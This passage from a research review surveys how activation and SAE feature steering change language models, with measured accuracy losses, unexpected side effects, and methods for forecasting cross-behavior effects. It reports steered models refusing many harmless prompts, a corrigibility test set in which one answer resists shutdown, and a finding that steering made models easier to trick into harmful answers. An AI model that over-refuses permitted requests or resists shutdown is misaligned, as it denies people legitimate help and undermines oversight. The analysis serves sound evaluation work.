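Coherence is a convenient measure of damage because it can be rated without an answer key, but it predicts accuracy only weakly. Across individual replies, the correlation between the two was 0.302 for Llama 8B and 0.307 for Llama 70B. The square of each correlation is about 0.09, so coherence accounts for only about 9% of the variation in whether an answer is correct.

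Replies with coherence ratings near 1 were correct 30% to 35% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while those rated 5 were correct 70% to 90% of the time. A steep drop in average coherence across a large group of replies is therefore a good reason to suspect a drop in accuracy, but the rating is a poor guide to whether a single reply is correct.

Some of the correlation also comes from the scoring. Replies without an answer tag automatically counted as wrong, and they were usually incoherent. Without that rule, the relation between coherence and correct reasoning might be even weaker.

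Under the rating instructions, coherence depends on whether ideas are clear, connected and well organized, not on whether they are true, so a fluent but mistaken solution can get the top score. A coherence rating could therefore miss the damage in the edited Llama 2 that wrote a readable but wrong solution to a math problem.

### Choosing features that cost less

Other experiments confirm that the loss of accuracy varies widely between features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) includes a small test on Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, a chat model from Google, with three features that were candidates for representing reasoning. Steering them at the same strength reduced accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the feature. The feature that reduced GPQA accuracy the most lowered the score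 on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 26.7% to 20.0%, while another lowered it to 10.0%.

A steered model can even seem to improve. Bhargav and Zhu (2025), in *Feature-Guided SAE Steering for Refusal-Rate Control using Contrasting Prompts*, looked for features in Llama-3 8B that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Suppressing their top-ranked feature made the model safer and raised its usefulness score by 11%. Steering two other features at the highest strength lowered that score by 16% and 26%. The score comes from AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges which of two replies is better, so it doesn't measure whether the model kept its knowledge or mathematical ability. Bhargav and Zhu also quote the 11% gain alongside a safety gain that came from a different steering strength.

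In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) choose features by how strongly their activity during answer generation correlates with success. They set each feature's steering strength to its average activity in successful answers, so the change stays within the feature's normal range. In one experiment on Gemma-2 2B, they steered with refusal features and varied the strength from zero to twice that average.

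| Strength | MMLU | Safe prompts refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 × natural | 52.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 × natural | 52.0% | 21.9% |
| 1.5 × natural | 51.4% | 36.7% |
| 2 × natural | 49.9% | 6.5% |

At natural strength, Llama lost only 0.2 points on MMLU, far less than Phi-3 Mini did, but it refused nine times as many harmless prompts. At double strength, the model collapsed. The collapse brought its refusals of harmless prompts back almost to normal, but it also left the model refusing hardly any harmful requests. Its MMLU score was still within 2.3 points of the original.

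The collapse probably didn't show up on MMLU because Cho and colleagues start steering at the last token of the prompt. The model answers an MMLU question with a single token, so steering affects only one position, whereas in a longer reply it affects every token the model writes. On GSM8K, steering with features chosen to improve accuracy reduced it from 54.4% to an average of 40.3% across three runs, with a standard deviation of 24.4 points. Dropping features that failed a validation test brought accuracy back up to 53.1%, still below the unsteered model.

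To measure the changed answers that an accuracy score can hide, Cho and colleagues define a side-effect ratio:

SER = answers that changed from right to wrong / all answers that changed between right and wrong

On MMLU, fine-tuning and feature steering improved Gemma-2 2B's accuracy by nearly the same amount, to 55.8% and 55.5% respectively. Fine-tuning corrected 1,616 wrong answers but turned 1,108 right answers wrong, so 41% of these changes were for the worse. Steering corrected 697 wrong answers and turned 182 right answers wrong, about a sixth as many as fine-tuning, so 21% of its changes were for the worse.

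### Steering only when a prompt looks harmful

Steering less often also limits the damage. O'Brien and colleagues amplified Phi-3 Mini's refusal feature only for prompts that a separate model classified as unsafe. With the feature at 12, MMLU accuracy was 66.2%, compared with 36.0% when every prompt was steered, and GSM8K accuracy was 84.7% instead of 35.6%. The model refused 9.1% of Wild Guard's safe prompts instead of 68.4%, and kept most of the safety gain.

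*REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a method that needs no separate model. The method suppresses the features that support a harmful reply and briefly amplifies refusal features at the start of the answer. Applied to every prompt, it reduced the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B-Base from 50.0% to 45.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 40.0% to 35.1% on GPQA. It also changed 26.4% of the model's answers across the two tests, although accuracy fell by less than five points on each. Ding and colleagues then added a gate that compares the SAE features active on a prompt with a pattern typical of harmful prompts, and steers only if they are similar enough. This restored accuracy to 49.9% on MMLU-Pro and 40.0% on GPQA, and reduced the share of changed answers to 0.1%.

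These tests used only 70 questions from MMLU-Pro and 30 from GPQA, repeated for each version of the intervention, which is too few to show how well the gate would work on a wider range of questions. When the gate does open, steering reduces accuracy as much as it would without a gate. If the gate wrongly flags a harmless chemistry question, the person asking gets an answer from the fully steered model, but this will barely affect average accuracy on exam questions if the gate seldom opens on them.

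It would be better to know which features are costly before using them. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict this for 300 features in each of four models. For a small steering strength α, the change in a later feature j is approximately

Δzⱼ ≈ α(gⱼ · d)

where gⱼ is the gradient of feature j with respect to the activation, and d is the steering direction. A direction that lines up with many of these gradients should disturb many later features. Duan therefore used statistics that are available without steering, such as how closely a feature's direction resembles others and which features tend to be active with it. These predicted side effects better than how often or how strongly the feature was active.

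When Duan used the predictions to select features and tested them on new texts, the benefit differed between models. In GPT-2 small, the selected features had more consistent effects and disturbed fewer later features relative to the size of their effect. In Llama 3.1 8B only the disturbance decreased, and in Pythia-70M only the consistency clearly improved. Duan added a feature's direction at a strength of 1 at a single token, which is a much gentler change than fixing a feature at 12 throughout a text. Duan also measured changes inside the model and in the model's own predictions, not accuracy on benchmarks. Applying Duan's predictions to Phi-3 Mini's 52 candidate features would show whether they can identify the ones that sharply reduce its accuracy in mathematics.

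## Four chat models: benchmarks that were protected and benchmarks that were not

Phi-3 Mini lost much of its accuracy when O'Brien and colleagues amplified its refusal feature. To limit this kind of damage, one could set a maximum accuracy loss beforehand and use the most effective steering that stays within it. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tried this on four chat models with seven to eight billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Most settings stayed within a three-point limit on the benchmarks it covered. On GSM8K, which the limit didn't cover, accuracy fell by about ten points on average.

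### Choosing a strength within a budget

Raj steered seven behaviors, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with users whatever they say). Each behavior has a set of questions with two opposite answers. For corrigibility, for example, the model accepts being shut down in one answer and resists in the other. The model reads each question once with each answer attached, and the steering vector is the average difference between the two activations:

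v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here hᵢ⁺ is the residual stream at the answer that shows the behavior, hᵢ⁻ is the residual stream at the opposite answer, and N ranges from 204 to 900 depending on the behavior. This method is called contrastive activation addition. Raj built a vector for every layer and gave the seven vectors at each layer the same length, so that a given strength α moves the activation equally far for every behavior.

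The behavioral effect is the change in the average probability of the answer that shows the behavior, counting only the two answers. Raj used a separate set of questions to find the layer where steering had the largest effect, then tested strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. Negative strengths suppress the behavior.

The capability limit applies only to the choice of strength. It covers MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For each benchmark k, Raj compared the steered and unsteered models on the same questions and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy. If Lₖ(α) is the lower end of that interval, a strength is allowed when

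min Lₖ(α) ≥ −ε

where the minimum is over the three benchmarks and the budget ε is 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05, meaning one, three or five percentage points. The chosen strength is the allowed one with the largest behavioral gain. If no allowed strength helps, the model stays unsteered. Raj calls the resulting trade-off between gain and budget the behavior–capability frontier.

Using the lower end of the interval makes the rule strict. Suppose steering affects whether the model answers correctly on 6% of 1,500 questions, correcting half of those answers and making the other half wrong. Accuracy stays the same, but the lower end of the interval is more than a point below zero, so this steering strength would fail the one-point budget.

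In some evaluations, capability plays no part in choosing the intervention strength. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) choose the strength that controls the behavior best and measure capability afterward. This shows how much capability the model loses at the most effective strength, but it might lose far less at a slightly weaker one.

### How many settings survived

Four models, seven behaviors and two directions of steering give 56 combinations for each budget. Raj fixed the layer and strength for each combination, then tested that setting on new questions. A setting passed if the behavioral gain was still clearly above zero and all three benchmarks still met the budget, judged by the same lower bound.

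| Budget | Combinations with any steering | Behavioral gain confirmed | Budget met on new questions | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | – | – | 43 (76.8%) |

The average behavioral gain across all settings was nearly the same on the new questions (0.124) as on the questions used for selection (0.125). Almost all the failures at the one-point budget came from the benchmarks.

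Raj acknowledges that the low survival rate under the tightest budget may partly reflect wide intervals rather than lost capability. When the interval is about as wide as the budget, a steering strength can pass the first test partly by luck and then fail on new questions. The low rate therefore doesn't show that steering did the most damage under that budget. Enforcing a one-point budget would require many more than 1,500 questions per benchmark.

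The benchmark that came closest to exceeding the budget was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and HellaSwag for the other three models. Protecting only MMLU would have allowed stronger steering in many of those cases.

### Two tests outside the budget

Raj then tested the settings chosen under the three-point budget on two benchmarks that had not been used to choose them. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, perplexity rose by an average of 6.6%, or about 0.06 nats. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.2 points, more than three times the budget for the protected benchmarks.

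The GSM8K result is less certain for individual conditions. Only 14 of the 56 had a confidence interval entirely below zero, because each score came from only 64 problems. If steering changes the correctness of a fifth of those answers, a ten-point drop has a margin of error of about 11 points. For the other 42 conditions, the test was too small to tell whether steering harmed mathematics. The average is more reliable, although the errors don't fully cancel because every condition used the same problems.

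All three protected benchmarks can be scored without the model generating any text. GSM8K requires a written solution, and Raj steers every token of it, so errors can accumulate. This probably happened in Llama 3.1 under refusal steering.

Raj gave each model 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviors. The replies revealed another failure, which benchmarks that only compare answer options can't detect. With refusal suppressed, Llama 3.1 failed to finish 7 of its 24 replies within 4,096 tokens, and with hallucination amplified it failed to finish 5. None of the other models had this problem.

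The behavioral effect didn't always carry over to open-ended replies either. On a 0-to-4 scale, a judge model rated sycophancy at 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering, as intended. But steering in either direction raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08. A steering strength chosen for its effect on two-option questions can therefore reduce accuracy without producing the intended change in conversation.

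### Random directions that disrupt predictions equally

Any large enough change to a model's activations might alter its answers, so Raj tested whether the learned directions mattered. In the strictest control, Raj drew 20 random directions for each of the 109 different nonzero settings and adjusted the strength of each direction until it changed the model's next-token predictions about as much as the real steering vector did. Raj measured these changes as KL divergences on 48 prompts about the six other behaviors and required the two values to agree within 10%. This was possible for 94.7% of the random directions.

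| Model | Behavioral gain, steering vector | Behavioral gain, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.168 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.088 | 0.000 |
| Mistral | 0.163 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.081 | 0.001 |

The random directions disrupted unrelated predictions just as much but had almost no effect on the target behavior, so general disruption can't explain the gains. But Raj reports only the behavioral effect of these controls. Running GSM8K on them would show whether the lost accuracy comes from the amount of disruption or from the specific directions that produced the gains. It would also test whether KL divergence, which takes little compute to measure, predicts the loss in mathematics.

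### A benchmark blind to steering strength

A flat benchmark score can also mean that the steering hardly acted on the model during the test. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) planned to use MMLU to measure how much capability a model loses when its replies are made more positive, but accuracy stayed flat at every steering strength they tried.

This happened because they added the vector only at the last token of the text at each step, so, as with CorrSteer, it affected every token of a written reply but only one position in an MMLU question. Layers after the intervention can still get information about the question from the unaltered activations at earlier tokens, which is probably why the answer was preserved.

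To check that MMLU could detect damage, Bhandari and Wade steered every position instead, and accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36. They then replaced MMLU as their main capability test with 200 GSM8K problems that required the model to write out its reasoning.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report figures with the same pattern in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*. Their steering makes a model rely on a supplied document when the document conflicts with what the model learned in training. They compared SPARE, an existing method that changes many SAE features, with their own method, KPI, which changed eight to ten in the experiments below. They normally steer only the last prompt token, but they also ran MMLU with every token steered.

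| Model and method | MMLU, last token steered | MMLU, all tokens steered | GSM8K, last token steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, unsteered | 64.1% | 64.1% | 38.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, SPARE | 64.2% | 24.2% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, KPI | 64.2% | 63.3% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 64.4% | 64.4% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SPARE | 64.3% | 30.1% | 37.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, KPI | 64.2% | 62.5% | 37.8% |
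| Gemma-2-9B, unsteered | 69.6% | 69.6% | 62.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, SPARE | 68.9% | 23.0% | 53.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, KPI | 69.6% | 67.1% | 61.0% |

SPARE and KPI look equally harmless on MMLU when they steer only the last token, but their scores differ by 32 to 44 points when they steer all tokens. With all tokens steered, the SPARE models scored close to or below chance and produced fragments of web addresses.

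SPARE lowered GSM8K accuracy by 3 to 10 points although it changed only one position, at the end of the prompt. The model can attend to that position for every token it writes, so the change can affect the whole solution. The GSM8K column is the most relevant for someone who plans to steer only the last token, because steering every token is a much harsher intervention.

### Cost at equal behavioral effect

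Bhandari and Wade mainly wanted to know whether steering reduces accuracy more in a quantized model, one whose weights are stored with 8 or 4 bits each instead of 16 to save memory. Comparing the versions at the same steering strength could be misleading. If the 4-bit model responds less at that strength, it may lose less accuracy only because the steering had less of its intended effect.

They therefore compare costs at equal behavioral effect. Let E(α) be the measured behavior at strength α. They first set a target some fraction f of the way from the unsteered behavior to the most extreme value observed:

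E* = E(0) + f·(E(extreme) − E(0))

Then they find the strength α* at which each version of the model reaches this target, and calculate

cost = accuracy(0) − accuracy(α*)

Bhandari and Wade choose the target for all three versions by testing the 16-bit model. They try f = 0.5 first, then 0.4 and 0.3, and take the first target that lowers that model's GSM8K score by less than ten points. This rule favors settings that do little damage, so the results don't show how much strong steering can lower scores.

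Sprejer and colleagues could compare prompting and Auto Steer in the same way, by turning Auto Steer down until both had the same effect on style.

Steering for positive sentiment lowered the scores of the 16-bit versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral by two to five points. The 8-bit versions lost one point less on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.6 points less to 0.7 points more. This interval lies within the three-point margin that Bhandari and Wade had set for calling two losses equivalent. The interval for the 4-bit versions was too wide to tell whether their losses were equivalent to those of the 16-bit versions.

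These figures reflect a correction to the scoring. The program that read the models' GSM8K answers had missed some correct ones that ended in a bare number. Fixing it changed 1,644 answers from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. That is about 3% of all answers if each of the 45 runs included 200 problems at six strengths, which is as large as the equivalence margin. Before the correction, one Llama run had seemed to lose too much accuracy at every target. A change in how a model words its answers can look like a loss of ability, as with the missing answer tags in the Auto Steer experiments.

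Quantization also lowered the models' accuracy even without steering. In the runs on reply length, Mistral's unsteered GSM8K accuracy was 54.5% at 16 bits, 48.0% at 8 and 36.5% at 4. The other three models lost between two and five points at 4 bits. The cost at equal effect compares each version with its own unsteered score, so it omits this loss, which someone deploying the 4-bit Mistral would have to add to the loss from steering.

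The 4-bit version of Mistral had a lower starting accuracy, but this can explain at most part of its sentiment result. When steered, it appeared to lose eight points less than the 16-bit version, and Bhandari and Wade attribute part of this difference to the 4-bit model having less accuracy to lose. But the 16-bit version lost only two to five points, so a difference of eight implies that steering raised the 4-bit model's accuracy by three to six points. A low starting score could reduce the loss to zero but couldn't produce a gain, so there must be another cause, possibly chance.

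Equal effect is also hard to define when strong steering breaks the model. In the length experiments, some models stopped writing at high strengths, and the formula treated a length of zero as the most extreme behavior, so the target fell in the range where replies were failing. Measured costs averaged 53 points where at least 30% of replies near the target strength failed, and 8 points where fewer than 5% did. Bhandari and Wade fixed the method by excluding strengths at which more than 10% of replies failed. Even then, the most a model could shorten its replies before it collapsed was between 12% and 30%, so Bhandari and Wade couldn't define a cost for shortening.

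### When MMLU is the most sensitive test

MMLU sometimes misses the damage, but it was the most sensitive of the three benchmarks used in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues instructed Llama-3.3-70B to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it back toward honesty or compassion. They tested the same steered models on MMLU and on two benchmarks that require written replies: MT-Bench, in which a judge model rates answers in multi-turn conversations, and AlpacaEval, in which the steered models' replies were compared with the unsteered model's.

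They steered every token, including those in the exam question, so steering could distort how a model processed the question before it began to answer. That probably explains why MMLU scores were sensitive here but flat when others steered only the last token. "Most sensitive" is a loose comparison, because accuracy points, ratings out of ten and win rates have no common unit.

The paper also compares three ways of steering. One adds the same vector at every token. The other two leave a token's activation unchanged if it already lies on the honest or compassionate side of a boundary. Otherwise, one moves the activation to a fixed target and the other reflects it across the boundary. The table shows the selected steering strengths, with trait and coherence scores out of 100.

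| Steering | Trait score | Coherence | MMLU points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, same vector everywhere | 75 | 89 | about 13 |
| Honesty, moved to target | 77 | 87 | 16.4 |
| Honesty, reflected | 62 | 89 | 3.3 |
| Compassion, same vector everywhere | 78 | 87 | about 7 |
| Compassion, moved to target | 75 | 91 | 3.9 |
| Compassion, reflected | 71 | 95 | 0.1 |

Reflection preserves capability best in this table, as Herbster and colleagues conclude, but it also has the weakest effect on both traits. For each trait, the methods that raised the trait score more also lowered the MMLU score more, although honesty scores of 75 and 77 are too close to rank. Reflection might still be ahead if the methods were compared at equal effect, but we can't tell from these results by how much.

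Coherence was a poor guide to the MMLU loss. All three kinds of honesty steering scored 87 to 89 for coherence, close to the unsteered model's 94, but their MMLU losses ranged from 3 to 16 points. The method that moves activations to a target did worst because ordinary text in Llama, including exam questions, often fell near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, so the method steered text that needed no correction.

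The disagreement remains with more methods and more tests. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma models. The ranking of the methods depended on which side effect was measured. No form of activation steering had a stronger intended effect than the main prompting method without also having a larger average side effect across eleven measures.

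Such an average can hide a severe loss. Each side effect counts as a fraction of its metric's full range, so a method that loses the entire range on one of the eleven metrics and nothing on the others averages 1/11, or 0.09. That is lower than the 0.12 that one of the most effective steering methods scored on the larger model. A method that destroyed one ability could therefore look safer than one that slightly weakened them all.

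### What a capability test needs

A capability test has to apply the intervention as actual use would. If a product will steer every token of a reply, a test that steers only one position is weak evidence of how the product will perform. A simple way to check a benchmark is to raise the steering strength until the model's replies clearly break down. If the score still doesn't move, its stability at lower strengths is no evidence of safety. MMLU would have failed this check in the CorrSteer experiments, where accuracy hardly moved when the model's behavior collapsed.

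The results for edited models under teacher forcing showed that if people will use a model to write, the test must include writing. For narrower uses, a test without writing can be enough. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) steer the last token and read the model's answers to moral questionnaires from its probabilities. They report that changes of up to 20% in relative strength preserved capability, as measured by MMLU. That is a reasonable check for a study of questionnaire answers.

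It would be much weaker evidence for a chatbot. Yu and colleagues describe their steering as similar to persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025 as directions for monitoring and controlling a model's character traits. Character traits show over a whole conversation, so anyone using such a vector to control a chatbot needs to know how it affects long replies as well as single answers.

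Finally, some tests must not be used to choose the intervention. New questions from the same benchmark show whether a setting passed by luck, and Raj's one-point budget shows how often that can happen. Detecting damage to other skills requires a different test, such as GSM8K in Raj's experiments. Adding GSM8K to the protected benchmarks would be sensible, but a good GSM8K score would then be partly a result of the selection, so another unprotected test would have to replace it.

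Even a well-chosen capability test can miss a loss of safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering typically changed accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, by less than 5%, but made models easier to trick into answering harmful requests.

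## Sixty-seven behaviors: what else changes when one is steered

In most steering experiments so far, researchers looked for side effects on a few benchmarks or behaviors they had picked beforehand. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered about 50 behaviors, one at a time, in each of three open models and scored the replies on 67 behaviors. A smaller study from 2024 had already shown that unexpected changes can appear at steering strengths that leave benchmark accuracy intact.

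### Social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 SAE features related to social bias and political ideology, at nine strengths between −20 and 20. Accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, stayed close to normal between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and fell sharply at more extreme strengths. Because the study steered the whole prompt as well as the reply, both tests exposed the model to the full intervention, but neither required a long written answer.

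The researchers used a benchmark called BBQ to measure nine kinds of social bias at steering strengths between −5 and 5. Raising the strength of a "gender bias awareness" feature from the bottom of that range to the top increased the gender bias score by 10%. It also increased the age bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily activate on texts about age.

Political answers also changed in unexpected ways. Steering a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while steering one for immigrants taking jobs changed it by only 3.9. The researchers had chosen features by the texts that activate them, but those texts don't always predict how steering a feature will affect the model's answers. Each probability estimate came from only 10 sampled answers, so small changes are uncertain.

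Instructions can have similar side effects. In the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024), the model chose anti-immigration answers 16% of the time when told to be generally in favor of abortion rights and 51% when told to be generally against abortion, although neither instruction mentioned immigration.

### One slope for every pair of behaviors

Ong and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The 67 behaviors range from showing empathy and giving examples to writing secure code and detecting harmful intent. For each behavior, they collected about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behavior and one suppressing it, and took the average difference in activations as the steering direction. They added this direction at one middle layer, at every token of the prompt and reply.

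A behavior can change only on prompts where it could appear. A request to fix a program, for instance, rarely calls for empathy. The researchers therefore used six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests.

They also limited the steering strength so that they wouldn't mistake broken text for a change in behavior. For each direction, they found the widest range of strengths in which every reply passed two checks. The unsteered model's perplexity on the reply could rise by at most 20%, or about 0.18 nats per token, and the reply couldn't be too repetitive. A later check showed that three directions in Gemma-3-4B had gone beyond this range, but these three contributed only about 3% of the total side effects.

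Within its range, each direction was tested at five evenly spaced strengths, with four replies per prompt at each strength. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every reply on all 67 behaviors, nearly all of them on a scale from 1 to 4. For steered behavior i, measured behavior j and prompt p, the researchers fitted a straight line through the 20 scores:

βᵢⱼₚ = Σ (α − ᾱ) sⱼₚ(α) / Σ (α − ᾱ)²

Here α is the steering strength, ᾱ is its average, and s is the judge's score. The slope β is the change in score per unit of strength. Averaging it over all P = 96 prompts gives one entry of what they call the cross-effect matrix:

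Mᵢⱼ = (1/P) Σ βᵢⱼₚ

Multiplying the entry by the width of the strength range, wᵢ, turns it into a change in points, Δᵢⱼ = wᵢMᵢⱼ.

Suppose the steered behavior is empathy, the measured one is giving examples, and the strengths run from −0.04 to 0.04. On one prompt, the average score for examples rises steadily from 2.0 to 2.4, so the slope is 0.4 / 0.08 = 5. Other prompts show smaller changes, and the average slope across all prompts is 3. The matrix entry is then 3, and Δ is 3 × 0.08 = 0.24 points.

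This is the difference in score between suppressing empathy as far as possible and amplifying it as far as possible. Full amplification would raise the score by only about 0.12 points over the unsteered model, half that difference. The point changes below are likewise twice the change from the unsteered model.

### How common side effects are

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
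| Behaviors that steering reliably changed | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size of these effects (points) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share of these effects above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

The first row counts the behaviors that the researchers could steer, but they measured side effects on all 67. Steering one behavior significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, though the number varied widely. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviors, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9. The largest side effect in that model came from steering it to explain its policies clearly when it declines a request, which changed its initiative score by 1.09 points.

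Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. This suggests that the side effects depend on the direction of steering. However, the control covered only six cells of the matrix and used one random seed, whereas Raj used 20 random directions per setting. Uniformly random directions are also a weak control, as the experiments on GPT-2 small showed. A stricter control would steer with the average difference between two unrelated sets of prompts.

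One pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix. In a matrix with only this pattern, every entry would be a product of two numbers:

Δᵢⱼ = aᵢbⱼ

The number aᵢ describes how strongly steering behavior i pushes the model along the pattern, and bⱼ describes how much behavior j changes as a result. At one end of the pattern, the model volunteers suggestions, gives examples and builds explanations step by step. At the other, it gives short, punchy answers.

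Many of the 22 to 33 side effects per behavior are therefore aspects of the same change. But in 43% to 50% of the significant effects, most of the change came from something other than the pattern. In the two Gemma models, the pattern accounted for a smaller share of the effects on core safety behaviors than of the effects overall.

### Why similar directions aren't enough

Cosine similarity measures how closely two steering directions point the same way. One might expect steering along one direction to raise the behavior associated with a similar one, so comparing directions before using them could be a shortcut for predicting these effects.

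However, side effects are often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs in which each behavior significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. This result held for nearly all of those pairs when Ong and colleagues retested them prompt by prompt.

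No similarity measure can predict both effects in such a pair, because it gives the same number whichever behavior comes first:

f(vᵢ, vⱼ) = f(vⱼ, vᵢ)

The single pattern above can produce effects with opposite signs. Suppose steering toward thoroughness makes replies more elaborate (a = 1), and steering toward uncertainty makes them less elaborate (a = −0.5). Suppose also that elaborate replies score higher on both thoroughness (b = 0.8) and uncertainty (b = 0.4), since they mention uncertainty more often. Steering toward thoroughness then raises the uncertainty score by 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, while steering toward uncertainty lowers the thoroughness score by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

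The opposite-signed pairs are a minority, so a similarity measure could still get most signs right. But cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects on behaviors held out from the fit, and the best of several adjusted versions explained 23%. The best version also differed between models, and choosing it required the measured matrix.

For refusal, the evidence conflicts. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a direction's similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reports that similarity to a refusal direction strongly predicted changes in safety behavior in five of six models. The tests differ, since Ong and colleagues didn't measure resistance to deliberate attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Similarity may help predict changes in that resistance but still fail as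 a general check.

### Forecasts from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues' own forecast treats the steered and measured behaviors differently. From 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered replies per model, they fitted a matrix W that predicts the activation a few layers later from the activation at the steering layer. They also fitted a probe rⱼ for each behavior, a direction along which those later activations predict the judge's score. The forecast is

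M̂ᵢⱼ = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

The matrix W maps the steering direction for behavior i to the later layer, and the dot product estimates how much the resulting change will affect behavior j. Swapping i and j gives a different number, so the predicted effect of steering i on j can have the opposite sign from that of steering j on i.

They tested it by holding out one steered behavior at a time and comparing the predicted and measured rankings of its side effects. They included only the 37 to 46 behaviors that the probes could detect reliably. The table gives average rank correlations.

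| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Cosine similarity, adjusted for how activations vary | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Side effects copied from the most similar behavior | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Estimated limit from measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast does better than similarity but is still far from the limit. Replacing the predicted change in activations with the change measured when steering the model helped noticeably only in Gemma-3-12B, so the probes seem to be the main weakness.

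Copying works best. It uses cosine similarity because similar directions tend to have similar effects on other behaviors, even though, as shown above, their similarity poorly predicts how they affect each other. But someone must already have measured the side effects of many behaviors.

Ong and colleagues emphasize how well the forecast predicts whether a behavior will rise or fall. Among the tenth of side effects predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. On pairs that both methods could score, the forecast was ahead of cosine similarity, a harder comparison, by only one to four percentage points, too little to rule out chance. Its clearer advantage is that it also covers behaviors for which nobody has found a working steering direction.

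It is less useful for finding the largest effects. When it picked the five behaviors most likely to change, 25% to 34% of its picks were among the largest measured effects. Picking the behaviors that change most under steering in general raised that share to between 42% and 54%, but this method also requires a measured matrix.

### Can a model judge 67 behaviors?

Every score in the matrix comes from an automated judge. A second judge from another model family rescored some of the replies, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.93. The judge's agreement with a person was much less consistent. One researcher rated replies for 15 behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, by correcting ratings that a language model had drafted. The rank correlation with the judge ranged from 0.30 to 1.00, and only four behaviors reached the team's pass mark of 0.70. Only one of the nine strongest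 side effects that Ong and colleagues list for Gemma-3-4B was on a behavior that passed.

Some automated judges are harsher than others, but this matters less when measuring a slope. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared 12 models as essay graders. Their scores correlated about equally well with human scores, but the harshest and most lenient graders were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. A judge that is equally harsh at every steering strength would still give the right slope, because a constant shift in the scores doesn't change it.

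Sunkavalli also found that when a judge gives several scores in one call, the scores tend to reflect a shared overall impression. Using a separate call for each score halved this effect. Ong and colleagues already score each behavior separately, but some of the effect may remain. It could make unrelated behaviors appear to change together.

Judges may also favor long replies. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no such bias when judges graded exam answers with a rubric, but nearly all the benefit of those rubrics came from including the official answer. Ong and colleagues' rubrics describe and illustrate each score without giving a correct answer, so the result may not carry over. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) warns that judges' verdicts depend on how a rubric is worded.

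Reply length is involved in the side effects. The directions that push hardest along the main pattern are nearly the same ones that change reply length most, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.94. But a model in which steering affects scores only through length explained just 11% to 19% of the variance in the matrix. After the researchers adjusted every score for the usual effect of length on unsteered replies, the main pattern still accounted for 71% to 76% of the variance.

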